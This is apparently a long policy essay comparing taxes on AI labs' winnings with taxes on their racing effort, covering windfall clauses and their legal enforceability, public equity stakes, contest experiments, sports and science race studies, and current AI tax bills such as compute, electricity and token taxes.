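A prize tax falls due when the government may be least able to collect it. A lab with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay, move its most valuable assets abroad or get the law changed. Before the race is won, a risk-neutral lab responds to the expected rate, which is the tax rate multiplied by the chance that the government collects. In a race for a money prize of 900, a 50% tax with a 40% chance of collection has the same effect as a certain tax of 20%, so effort falls from 600 to 480 instead of 300. With that chance of collection, even a 100% tax, the highest possible, couldn't halve effort (own arithmetic).

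Both limits apply at once. If money is two thirds of the prize and there is a 50% chance of collecting the tax, even a 100% tax cuts effort by only a third.

The government is probably least likely to collect from winners of the largest prizes. Suppose 80% of victories are ordinary and worth 500, while the other 20% bring a decisive advantage worth 2,500, so the average prize is still 900. If only ordinary winners pay a 50% tax, the government collects from four winners out of five but takes just 22% of the average prize, and effort falls only to 467 (own arithmetic).

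Such a tax could also make the decisive advantage more tempting. Suppose a lab can either sell its current model for a sure 500 or bet everything on a 15% chance of the 2,500. Without a tax, it sells, because the bet is worth only 375 on average. If it expects to pay 50% on the sale but nothing on a decisive victory, it would keep only 250 from selling, so it takes the bet. If it also had to pay 50% on a victory, the bet would be worth 187.5 and the lab would sell (own arithmetic).

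An effort tax avoids most of this because the government can collect it every few months, while labs still depend on chip suppliers, electricity and courts. Repeal also matters less. A lab that expects the government to abolish an effort tax next year still has to pay this year, but a prize tax that labs expect the government to abolish before the finish has no effect on them now. (Labs can still move new data centres abroad to avoid an effort tax, with the drawbacks of any one-sided national tax.)

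### What if the government takes everything?

A government might also take more than it promised. Once the race is over, the labs have already spent their money, so a higher tax can no longer reduce their effort. Labs can foresee this. If a government promises a 30% tax, but labs see a 25% chance that it will take the whole prize, the expected rate is 47.5%. Effort in the three-lab race is then 315, compared with 420 if they believed the promise (own arithmetic).

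Fear of expropriation might suit a government that only wanted less racing, but it would also discourage useful research, and it gives labs a reason to become too powerful to expropriate. If the government seizes everything from weak winners and nothing from strong ones, labs gain little from a narrow victory but keep the full value of a decisive one.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) cites a precedent from the Belgian Congo for its proposal. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, afraid of criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

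### The terms of a windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues later modelled. They want AI companies to sign it as a binding contract before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall. What a company must donate depends on its annual profit before tax as a share of the world's total output. The first two columns below give their illustrative terms, and the last is own arithmetic:

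| Profit as a share of world output | Donation from profit in this bracket | Donation as a share of all profit at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the first bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and donates $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. If all three labs in a race for 900 expected to give up this share, effort would fall from 600 to 541 (own arithmetic). The clause would not slow a race for profits of up to $268 billion a year, because a company in that economy would owe nothing on them.

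O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of such profits about $650 million in present value, in 2010 dollars. The promise is cheap because the windfall is unlikely and far away. The closer a company gets to a windfall, the more the promise costs, so the companies that matter most may no longer want to sign.

The clause would also have to work alongside taxes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay critical of the proposal, points out that a donation based on pre-tax profit and a high profit tax could together take more than the company earns. Basing the donation on after-tax profit would solve this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a suitable tax replace the donation, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify.

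### Could anyone enforce it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause would be legal and binding in the United States. A court should judge directors by what the promise was expected to cost when they made it, just as it would if they had granted stock options that later became worth billions. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities.

English law looks less favourable. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, examines what a court could do if a company broke its promise before earning the windfall. The usual remedy is compensation, but courts ignore losses that they consider "remote speculation", and a judge might well see the claim that a company is about to earn 1% of world output that way. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but not if the recipients had given nothing in return or if money seemed an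 adequate remedy. It also wouldn't undo a sale of the technology to an outside buyer who acted in good faith.

A company could therefore profit from breaking the contract. Suppose it owes $500 billion and sees a 30% chance that a court will make it pay in full. If it breaks the contract, it can expect to pay $150 billion on average, so it gains unless its legal bill exceeds $350 billion (own arithmetic). *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a companion study, concludes that weak remedies could make the agreement practically unenforceable.

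Contracts can reduce the problem. The parties could let a panel of experts decide how likely the windfall was, although the company would push for sceptics on the panel. They could also agree in advance that the windfall was not remote speculation, but an English court might strike out that term as a penalty. Promising shares instead of cash looks better, because courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

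O'Keefe and colleagues address several simpler ways to avoid paying. A company couldn't escape by moving profits to a subsidiary, because the clause would cover subsidiaries too. Selling the technology at its full value wouldn't help, since the price would count as profit. The small payments in the 1% bracket would get the company used to paying and provide evidence that it meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court.

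None of this would stop a winner that could bribe or threaten judges, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that a clause alone probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks the law. Bova and colleagues are more optimistic, since companies in their model rarely want to withdraw even after they learn who is ahead. That is somewhat reassuring about behavior during the race, but a lab that has already won no longer needs its rivals to honor the agreement.

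### Could a windfall clause speed up the race?

Having to donate the money doesn't necessarily make winning less attractive. *A Windfall Clause for CEO* argues that the clause would take profits from a broad group of investors and let the company's managers decide how to spend them. If a chief executive owns 10% of a company that must donate half its profits, her own share falls to 5% of the total, but she may also get to direct the donated half. She gains if she values a dollar for a cause of her choice at more than ten cents of her own money (own arithmetic). Her rivals, meanwhile, may dread seeing trillions go to causes they oppose. The clause would then convert taxable money into a form of power that can't be taxed.

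The essay proposes fixing the recipients in advance, for example by paying everyone in the world an equal amount of cash. If all companies chose the same recipients, it would matter less who won. A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' designs already give the money to a trust outside the company's control. The essay's author answered that he knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would strongly influence its design if one did.

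A clause could also make racing more profitable by making it more acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that companies that sign will face less risk of expropriation. Suppose labs see a 25% chance that the government will seize the whole prize, and signing a clause that takes 10% of the prize lowers this chance to 10%. Signing then raises the share of the prize they can expect to keep from 75% to 81%, and total effort from 450 to 486 (own arithmetic).

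Cheaper staff would have a similar effect. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. In the earlier example where talent makes up 40% of the cost of racing, a 23% fall in pay would cancel the effect of donating 10% of the prize (own arithmetic). A fall that large is unlikely if every lab signs, because none would then stand out as more responsible.

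A psychological version of this objection is that signing the clause might make executives feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many good policies carry this risk and that the clause is still worth having. That may be true if the main purpose is to share wealth, as theirs is, but it is a weaker defence if the aim is to slow a race.

### Shares, warrants and deposits

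A government could avoid having to tax the winner afterward by taking a share of each lab before the race ends, most simply by owning stock. But a public shareholder shares the lab's costs as well as its gains. For the other owners, a public stake of any size therefore works like a profit tax with full deductions, which raises revenue but leaves racing effort unchanged.

Public ownership could even increase effort if the people who control a lab are racing for power. Suppose the prize is 600 in money and 300 in power, and the public owns half of each lab but the remaining owners keep all the power. Those owners receive half of the money and pay half of the costs, so the power is worth twice as much relative to their costs, and total effort rises from 600 to 800 (own arithmetic).

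Warrants avoid part of this problem. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth using only if the lab's value rises above that price. If three labs compete for a prize of 900 in money and the government is entitled to half of any increase above the money each lab started with, it takes nothing from the losers and bears none of their losses. Effort falls from 600 to 415, just as it does under the earlier profit tax that let only the winner deduct its costs. With a 5% share, effort falls only to 586 (own arithmetic). O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could use related instruments, stock options and bonds that convert into shares, to pay what they owe under a windfall clause.

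A winner with a decisive advantage could ignore its shareholders as easily as its tax bill. The government could protect itself by selling its shares before the race ends, but the buyers would then bear the risk of not being paid.

A deposit is more secure because the government already holds the money. Suppose each lab deposits 100 in cash, which the losers get back and the winner forfeits if it doesn't pay its tax. If the government has no other way to make the winner pay, the winner will give up at most 100, whatever the official tax rate, so effort falls from 600 to 533. To make a 50% tax on 900 fully enforceable, each lab would have to deposit 450, or 1,350 in total (own arithmetic). Deposits that large would also drain labs that were short of cash, slowing the race before anyone owed tax.

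### What have AI companies promised?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its shareholders approved. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline it has not yet announced. If each step is half of the baseline, the fund could receive up to 13% once the company's value reached three times the baseline (own arithmetic).

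A share that grows with success looks like a windfall clause with a much lower threshold, but Anthropic would own the fund, and the board could decide not to add the extra shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who sees the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations by the fund, which partly addresses the worry about executives' influence, but it has not said who will choose the recipients.

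OpenAI is structured differently. A nonprofit foundation controls the company and has committed $1 billion to grants. It isn't obvious that the foundation wants OpenAI to race less, since it depends on the company's success. In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay returns directly to the public. Boston 25 News reports that Elon Musk has pledged to donate some SpaceX shares. According to The National, the pledge is one share for every American child, worth about $10.7 billion in total.

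Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the United States 5% of their equity. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such stakes in six companies at about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if their prices rose 10% a year. Hill and Menke consider this far too little for America's public finances, and say the same of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% tax paid in shares. In the simple model, even the Sanders plan would not slow the race, because the public would bear half of the labs' costs as well as receive half of the prize.

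The other companies have not agreed to Altman's plan. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out. Trump has since said that he "might" take stakes in AI companies. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, a deal that CoinGape describes as a possible model. If the government bought new shares in a lab on those terms, the lab would have more money to race with, whereas buying existing shares from other investors would not have that effect.

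A public stake may also weaken the case for other restraints. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. A government that owned 5% of every leading lab would lose money if a tax or safety rule reduced the labs' value, so it might hesitate to impose either.

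## How do real contestants respond to larger prizes and higher costs?

People compete harder for larger prizes, both in the laboratory and in professional sport, and there is some evidence that they also become less careful. Few studies vary the cost of effort. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that taxes the prize in one group and effort in another, so the claim that the two taxes work equally well still rests on theory. Laboratory results suggest that the effort tax might work slightly better, because many people will pay to win even when winning earns them nothing.

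### Most people spend too much

In a typical laboratory contest, each participant receives some money, decides how much of it to spend on raffle tickets, and keeps the rest. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, so in theory each should have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 such studies and reports significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%. In some studies, people spent so much that they lost money on average.

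People also overspend in all-pay auctions, but they come much closer to the prediction in tournaments where each person's result is their effort plus a random amount and the best result wins.

Overspending gets worse with more rivals. Lim and colleagues varied the number of contestants and found the following (the last column is own arithmetic):

| Contestants | Spending above the prediction | Total spending as a share of the prize |
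|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 230% | 293% |

In the simple model, cutting the number of contestants from nine to four lowers total spending only from 89% of the prize to 75%. In this experiment, groups of four spent less than half as much as groups of nine. A prize tax that kept some labs out of the race could therefore reduce effort by more than the model predicts.

The size of people's budgets matters too, although in theory it shouldn't. In an experiment of his own, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which each person should spend 22.5. He varied neither the prize nor the cost of effort. People with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and people with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Someone who had no idea how to play and picked an amount at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one, so mistakes could explain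 much of the difference. (Sheremeta adds that people with more money may simply be more willing to spend it.)

Mistakes of this kind don't cost much. If three rivals each spend the predicted amount, a fourth contestant who spends twice that still earns 40% of the profit they would make by playing perfectly (own arithmetic). Contestants also have trouble learning from experience, because after each round they find out only whether they won.

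Contestants who overspend still respond to incentives. According to Sheremeta's 2018 review, most predictions about what raises or lowers effort hold in the laboratory, including the prediction that people exert more effort for a larger prize. This supports a prize tax, but it concerns only the direction of the response, not its size. In the entry experiment by Morgan and colleagues, for example, the response was smaller than predicted.

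Silipo (2005) varied the prize in a patent race where two people could cooperate instead of competing. Evenly matched pairs cooperated often, but when the prize was small, their cooperation usually broke down as they neared the end of the race. A prize tax might therefore make an agreement between labs less stable, though one experiment is weak evidence for that.

### Some people compete for nothing

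Sheremeta also tested whether people like winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds in groups of four with a prize of 120, he asked participants how much they would spend in a contest for a prize of zero. He told them that they would have to pay and would receive no money if they won. More than 40% still spent something. Those who spent more on the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, although the correlation was modest at 0.31.

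Other experimenters have replicated this result, but researchers disagree about what it means. Some participants may have thought the experimenter expected them to spend something, and people who make mistakes in ordinary contests presumably make them here too.

If people value winning for its own sake, that pleasure, like power, is part of the prize that can't be taxed, so taxing the prize no longer has the same effect as taxing effort.

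Suppose an experimenter repeated the contest for 120 with budgets of 60, and added either a 50% prize tax or a 100% effort tax. Average effort, before any tax on it, would depend on why people overspend (own arithmetic, apart from the 29.3 that Sheremeta observed):

| | No tax | Prize tax of 50% | Effort tax of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the simple model | 22.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| People also value winning itself | 29.3 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
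| People choose at random | 30.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

In the second row, winning is worth an extra 36 to each person, which is enough to explain the spending Sheremeta observed. In the third row, the effort tax reduces effort even among people who don't understand the game, because a budget of 60 now buys at most 30 units of effort. The prize tax has no effect on them because they ignore the prize.

Some explanations for contestants' unusual spending imply that the two taxes would have the same effect. In an experiment by Mago and colleagues, 67% of participants behaved as if they wanted to earn more than their rivals, which makes people compete harder. Both taxes still affect them equally, because their effort depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost of effort. The same is true of people who misjudge their odds, or who dislike losing money more than they like gaining it (own arithmetic).

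Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy changed only the shape of the cost of effort. For some participants each unit cost the same, while for others each unit cost more than the last. They also either raffled the whole prize or divided it in proportion to effort. The predicted effort was the same in every version. People came closer to it when they shared the prize, and closer still when costs also rose with each unit. Labs that divide a market might overspend less than labs that expect a single winner, even if the theory predicts the same effort in both cases. The reason may be that nobody wins a shared prize outright.

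Talking worked better than any of these changes. When Cason and colleagues let two contestants communicate, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing.

### Prize gaps in golf and motor racing

Professional sport offers larger stakes and more experienced competitors. In *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, Ehrenberg and Bognanno compared scores across American professional golf tournaments in 1984. After accounting for course difficulty, weather, and the skill of the player and the rest of the field, they found strong evidence that the level and structure of the prizes affected how well golfers played.

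Racing drivers, unlike golfers, can easily endanger each other. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied motor races with different gaps between the prizes for higher and lower places. With larger gaps, drivers performed better and drove less safely, and both effects peaked at the higher end of the range. After accounting for the size of the gap in dollars, they found that the distribution of the prize money had little further influence on performance.

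This fits the theory that effort depends on the winner-loser gap, and it is some of the best evidence that a tax that narrows the gap could reduce both racing effort and recklessness. But if the effects level off once the gap is large enough, a tax on an enormous prize might barely change how labs behave.

Becker and Huselid studied a single season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. *Prize Structure and Performance* covers 1,114 NASCAR races between 1975 and 2009 and also supports the theory's prediction about prize gaps. In all three sports studies, the prize varied but the cost of effort didn't. The organisers chose the prizes, so the events with the largest prizes may differ from the others in ways that researchers can't fully account for.

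Some contestants avoid gambles that they should take in theory. In a laboratory tournament, Nieken (2010) let participants choose how much luck would affect their results, and they were reluctant to choose the more variable option even when it would have earned them more on average.

### When scientists race to publish

When scientists determine a protein's three-dimensional structure, they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public database, along with objective measures of its quality. These measures make it possible to see how much quality researchers give up when they hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the prize for each structure by estimating how important it looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competitors, who finished sooner and produced lower-quality work.

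Studies of the most important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The relationship between importance and quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that competition for credit causes at least part of the rush.

This is probably the field study closest to the case of an AI lab that skips safety tests, because the scientists save time by doing less careful work. But their prize is mainly reputation, which an income tax would leave mostly untouched. Hill and Stein's results also suggest that larger prizes do some of their harm by attracting more competitors, as in the models where a prize tax makes a race safer by keeping labs out.

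### An experiment with safe and unsafe steps

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited pairs of people online to play the two-company game described earlier, in which unsafe moves are faster than safe ones. Each pair competed for a prize worth £2, but the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had played unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if they had made fewer unsafe moves. The three groups had 98, 105 and 138 participants.

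The experiment resembles a test of one kind of prize tax, although it varied neither the prize nor the cost of a move. To someone who cares only about average earnings, a 60% risk of losing everything is equivalent to a certain 60% tax on the winner's earnings. The groups in effect faced a tax whose rate rose with the winner's recklessness, like the one Naudé and Dimitri propose.

People chose the unsafe move only slightly less often when the maximum risk was higher. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference between the 10% group and the other two was statistically significant. A figure caption in the paper has the direction of this difference backwards. Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned to compare only the two higher risks, and they found no difference between them. People's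 willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played.

The rules may explain part of this. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the other player always plays safe. A single unsafe move turns a tie into a win, and because it is one move out of nine, it adds a risk of only 10% even in the 90% group. It raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to 99 points (own arithmetic). A penalty based on average behaviour can therefore leave a strong incentive to make one unsafe move at the right moment, and a tax based on a lab's overall safety record would have the same weakness.

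The other player's actions mattered more. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe move more than doubled if the opponent had just made one (own calculation from the paper's regression). If labs behave like this, a tax that makes one lab more careful could also make its rivals more careful, unlike in the models where a rival takes whatever risk the first lab gives up.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each person's first move. Among people who had just played unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again (own arithmetic). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after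 their planned comparisons had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the game with language models playing. It also varies the risk but not the prize, and adds races between three, four and five companies. The seven models it tested had no common strategy. Some models that played unsafe about equally often responded quite differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Adding companies had no consistent effect.

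Some of the models also lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected earnings, even though they could recall the rules. The models' choices could change when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabelled the moves, even though the rules stayed the same. Language models would be a cheap way to test different taxes on thousands of simulated races, but a government couldn't learn much from results this fragile about how companies run by people will behave.

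### Do taxes reduce innovation?

Studies of real taxes are less artificial than laboratory experiments. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2022) followed American inventors who had patented since 1920 and compared them as state taxes changed. Higher taxes on personal income and company profits reduced the number of patents but not their average quality, and led inventors to move to other states. The effects on individual states were large, but some of what they lost went to other states, so a national tax should have a smaller effect.

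The tax on company profits may have reduced patenting because companies often can't use their deductions in full. Another possible reason is that companies moved to states with lower taxes, where they can also deduct their research costs.

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, are much more doubtful that tax rates matter. They linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% received more than 22% of all inventors' income. In their model of career choice, lower taxes on high incomes do little for innovation because the inventors who matter most would earn so much that they would choose the same career anyway.

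This holds even if people don't know in advance whether they will succeed. Suppose a career pays $50,000 a year, with a 1% chance of paying $20 million instead. A 50% tax on the $20 million lowers average pay by 40%. But to someone who values every doubling of income equally, the tax is only as bad as a 0.7% pay cut (own arithmetic), so it would hardly affect their choice of career.

The two papers don't really contradict each other, because Akcigit and colleagues measured how much inventors patent and where they live, while Bell and colleagues modelled whether people become inventors at all. The second paper is more worrying for a prize tax, because if AI founders see their prospects as the potential inventors in that model do, a tax on enormous gains would raise money without slowing them down. This is less likely for a company with many shareholders.

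Evidence on the cost of research comes mostly from subsidies, which work like an effort tax in reverse. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D tax credits work?*, studied nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. When tax changes made research 10% cheaper, companies did about 1% more of it at first and nearly 10% more in the long run. The long-run figure is close to the prediction of the simplest Tullock contest, where a 10% fall in the cost of effort raises effort by 11% (own arithmetic). The match may be a coincidence, because most of the companies' research had nothing to do with winner-take-all races. If AI labs take as long to adjust to an effort tax, much of the race could be over before they slow down.

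None of these studies separates racing from useful research. A patent may describe a real improvement or merely block a competitor, so a fall in the number of patents doesn't show which kind a tax discouraged.

### How similar are AI labs?

AI labs differ from the participants in these studies, and the differences don't all have the same likely effect on spending. Experts run the labs, so they should make fewer basic mistakes than students playing a raffle. Labs may also have less room to overspend. In the two laboratory studies without significant overspending, people could spend at most 75% and 28% of the prize (own arithmetic). If the prize in AI is worth trillions of dollars, even Anthropic's $131 billion is a smaller share of the prize than either of those limits.

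Other differences between experiments and AI races make overspending more likely in the races. Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less when they had earned their budget instead of receiving it from the experimenter, and when it arrived in small instalments instead of all at once. Most AI labs spend investors' money and raise it in very large amounts. An AI race with a decisive winner would also happen only once, so labs couldn't learn from dozens of rounds as students can.

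Average behavior in laboratory contests is also an unreliable guide to how a few AI labs would respond to a tax. People in identical positions choose very different amounts of effort, and the same person often changes course from round to round. These differences would largely cancel out if a government taxed thousands of firms, but with only a few labs in the race, the effect of a tax would depend on who happens to run them. One chief executive who wanted to win regardless of expense could keep the others racing too.

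The sport and science studies are therefore useful because they show that skilled people with a lot at stake also respond to the size of the prize. I trust them more on the direction of the effect than on its size, since no golf tournament or protein is worth nearly as much as control of a new technology.

The evidence is weakest on catastrophes. In the AI-race experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback. A racing driver may injure other people but doesn't end motor racing, and other scientists can correct a poor protein structure. None of these studies exposed everyone to a disaster that any one competitor could cause, so we can't learn from them whether fear of a shared disaster makes people more careful or more eager to finish first. A cheap follow-up could use the same online game but have each unsafe move raise the risk that both players lose everything. It could then tax the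 prize in some pairs and unsafe moves in others.

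## Which existing and proposed taxes fall on effort, and which on the prize?

Most new proposals for taxing AI fall on labs' inputs or on their sales. The taxes that already fall on the prize are mostly flat profit taxes with generous deductions, and no government appears to have a dominance tax on AI. Few sponsors of these taxes want to slow a race. They want money for displaced workers, lower electricity bills or a public share of the gains. (One exception is the paper that TaxProf Blog's *Faivre & Cen* introduces, which includes rapid frontier development among the harms that a tax might address.)

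Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for American governments that range from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs. The following taxes and proposals matter most for a race between labs:

| Tax | Base | Rate | Status | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tax (Salinas) | Power used by data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill, August 2026 | Effort tax on compute |
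| Data-centre tax (Wyden) | Operators' gross receipts | Low single digits | White paper, August 2026 | Effort tax on compute |
| US chip tariff | Some imported AI chips | 25% | Began January 2026 | Effort tax, mainly on foreign buyers |
| Token tax (Casar) | Value of tokens or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | House bill, August 2026 | Flat tax on sales |
| AI revenue tax (Schatz) | AI companies' revenue | Progressive | Draft, March 2026 | Partly a dominance tax |
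| Digital services taxes | Revenue from local users | 2% in Britain | In force in several countries | Flat tax on sales |
| US corporate tax | Profit | 21% | In force | Flat profit tax with deductions |
| Global minimum tax | Large multinationals' profit in each country | 15% | In force in many countries | Floor under flat profit taxes |
| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a normal level | Up to 100% in past wars | No AI version in force | Depends on the normal level |
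| Progressive corporate tax (Avi-Yonah) | Profit above a normal return | Rises steeply with profit | Academic proposal | Partly a dominance tax |
| Share tax (Sanders) | Shares in AI companies | 50% | Senate bill, June 2026 | Depends on how labs raise money |

Casar's bill went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, *To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage*), and Sanders's went to the Senate Finance Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*, 2026). Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

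### Compute, chips and electricity

Writers disagree about what a "compute tax" would cover. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a tax on the computing power that trains models, while Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes one on every unit of computation behind AI. Only the first would leave customers' use of AI untaxed, but the tax authority would have to distinguish training from other uses of computing power.

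Sanders's bill could be a starting point, because it covers developers of models that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this threshold each year as training methods improve. But a threshold like this measures the compute used to train a finished model, and most research compute goes into experiments.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposed data-centre tax would apply to research and customer compute alike. A tax on receipts alone could miss the compute that a company uses itself, since nobody pays for it. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) therefore sets a minimum taxable amount. This is part of the cost of buildings and equipment plus the year's rent, wages and electricity, with a profit margin typical of the technology industry added. The tax applies to this amount if it exceeds actual receipts.

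The minimum could apply, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets and to data centres that mainly serve a customer with at least $2 billion a year in such expenses. For a large lab, this would be an effort tax on compute. The staff have not yet decided how to treat data centres abroad, which is a serious gap if labs can move their training there.

Michel (2026) objects that a tax on revenue could exceed 100% of profit. For example, a 3% tax would take 150% of the profit of a data centre with a 2% margin (own arithmetic). But an effort tax has to fall on labs whether or not they make money, and a revenue tax could slow a loss-making lab because it is owed regardless of profit, the same feature Michel criticises.

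Electricity is easier to measure because data centres already have meters. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas expects her proposed electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about 0.25% of the $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026 (own arithmetic), so the tax would hardly slow them down. Companies could also reduce their tax bills without doing less computation by buying more efficient chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a similar tax that grows with a data centre's energy use, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*.

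The American chip tariff exempts chips for data centres in the United States. It mainly taxes chips that pass through the country to buyers abroad, including those in China. It is therefore a one-sided effort tax on foreign rivals, with little direct effect on American labs.

Several American states subsidise the inputs that these proposals would tax. Ohio expected its sales-tax exemption for data centres to cost $136 million in 2026, but it cost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. The governor then paused new applications. Similar exemptions cost Virginia and Georgia almost $2 billion each and Texas just over $1 billion. Together the four states gave up more than three times what Salinas's tax would raise nationwide (own arithmetic).

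Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, expects companies to build the same data centres without subsidies. If he is right, ending the exemptions would save the states money without slowing the race. In the simple contest model, however, ending them would slow the race, because any increase in the cost of effort does.

Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately. Spreading the deduction for a server over the usual five-year schedule would raise the server's after-tax cost to a profitable company by about 3% (own arithmetic, discounting future tax savings at 8% a year). A loss-making lab would be affected only if its cloud supplier raised prices.

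The Tax Policy Center argues that an AI tax can't both raise a lot of money and slow AI much, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. This is a reasonable worry about AI services, which customers can stop buying, but it doesn't hold for racing effort in the simplest contest. The three labs in the earlier example spend a total of 600 on effort and the effort tax, whatever the tax rate, so raising it from 100% to 300% would cut effort from 300 to 150 and raise revenue from 300 to 450 (own arithmetic).

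### Tokens and AI services

A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and labs bill many customers by the token. Under Representative Greg Casar's bill, a large AI company would owe a percentage of the value of its tokens or of its AI revenue, whichever amount is greater. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that rates of 2% and 3% would apply while unemployment is at or below 5%. According to TaxProf Blog, Casar told the *New York Times* that he included both bases so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by redefining a token.

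The tax would be relatively easy to collect because, as an op-ed in The American Prospect points out, AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But it would tax sales rather than racing, so two labs with equal sales would owe the same even if one spent ten times as much on research. A lab that gave its model away might owe nothing. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the tax on models that anyone can download would fall on the company that deploys the model, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

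How much research the token tax would reach depends on which tokens it covers. Casar's office refers to tokens that companies sell, but PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed. When a lab's model writes code for the lab's next model, it processes tokens that nobody buys. Taxing those tokens would make part of the token tax an effort tax. The government would have to estimate their value, since they have no market price. PRIA adds that the bill excludes some research uses. If that exclusion covered a lab's own research, the tax would fall almost entirely on sales.

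Korinek and Lockwood argue that a good AI tax must distinguish final services from investment in productive capital. Economists usually prefer to tax final services, since taxing investment also reduces future output. A government that wanted to slow a race would prefer to tax investment.

A token tax can still slow a race because labs race partly for future sales. The winner would sell more than the losers and so pay more tax, and no lab could reduce its bill by spending more on research, which makes the tax similar to a flat profit tax without deductions. The token tax rate would also rise with unemployment, so labs that expected AI to replace many workers would expect to pay more.

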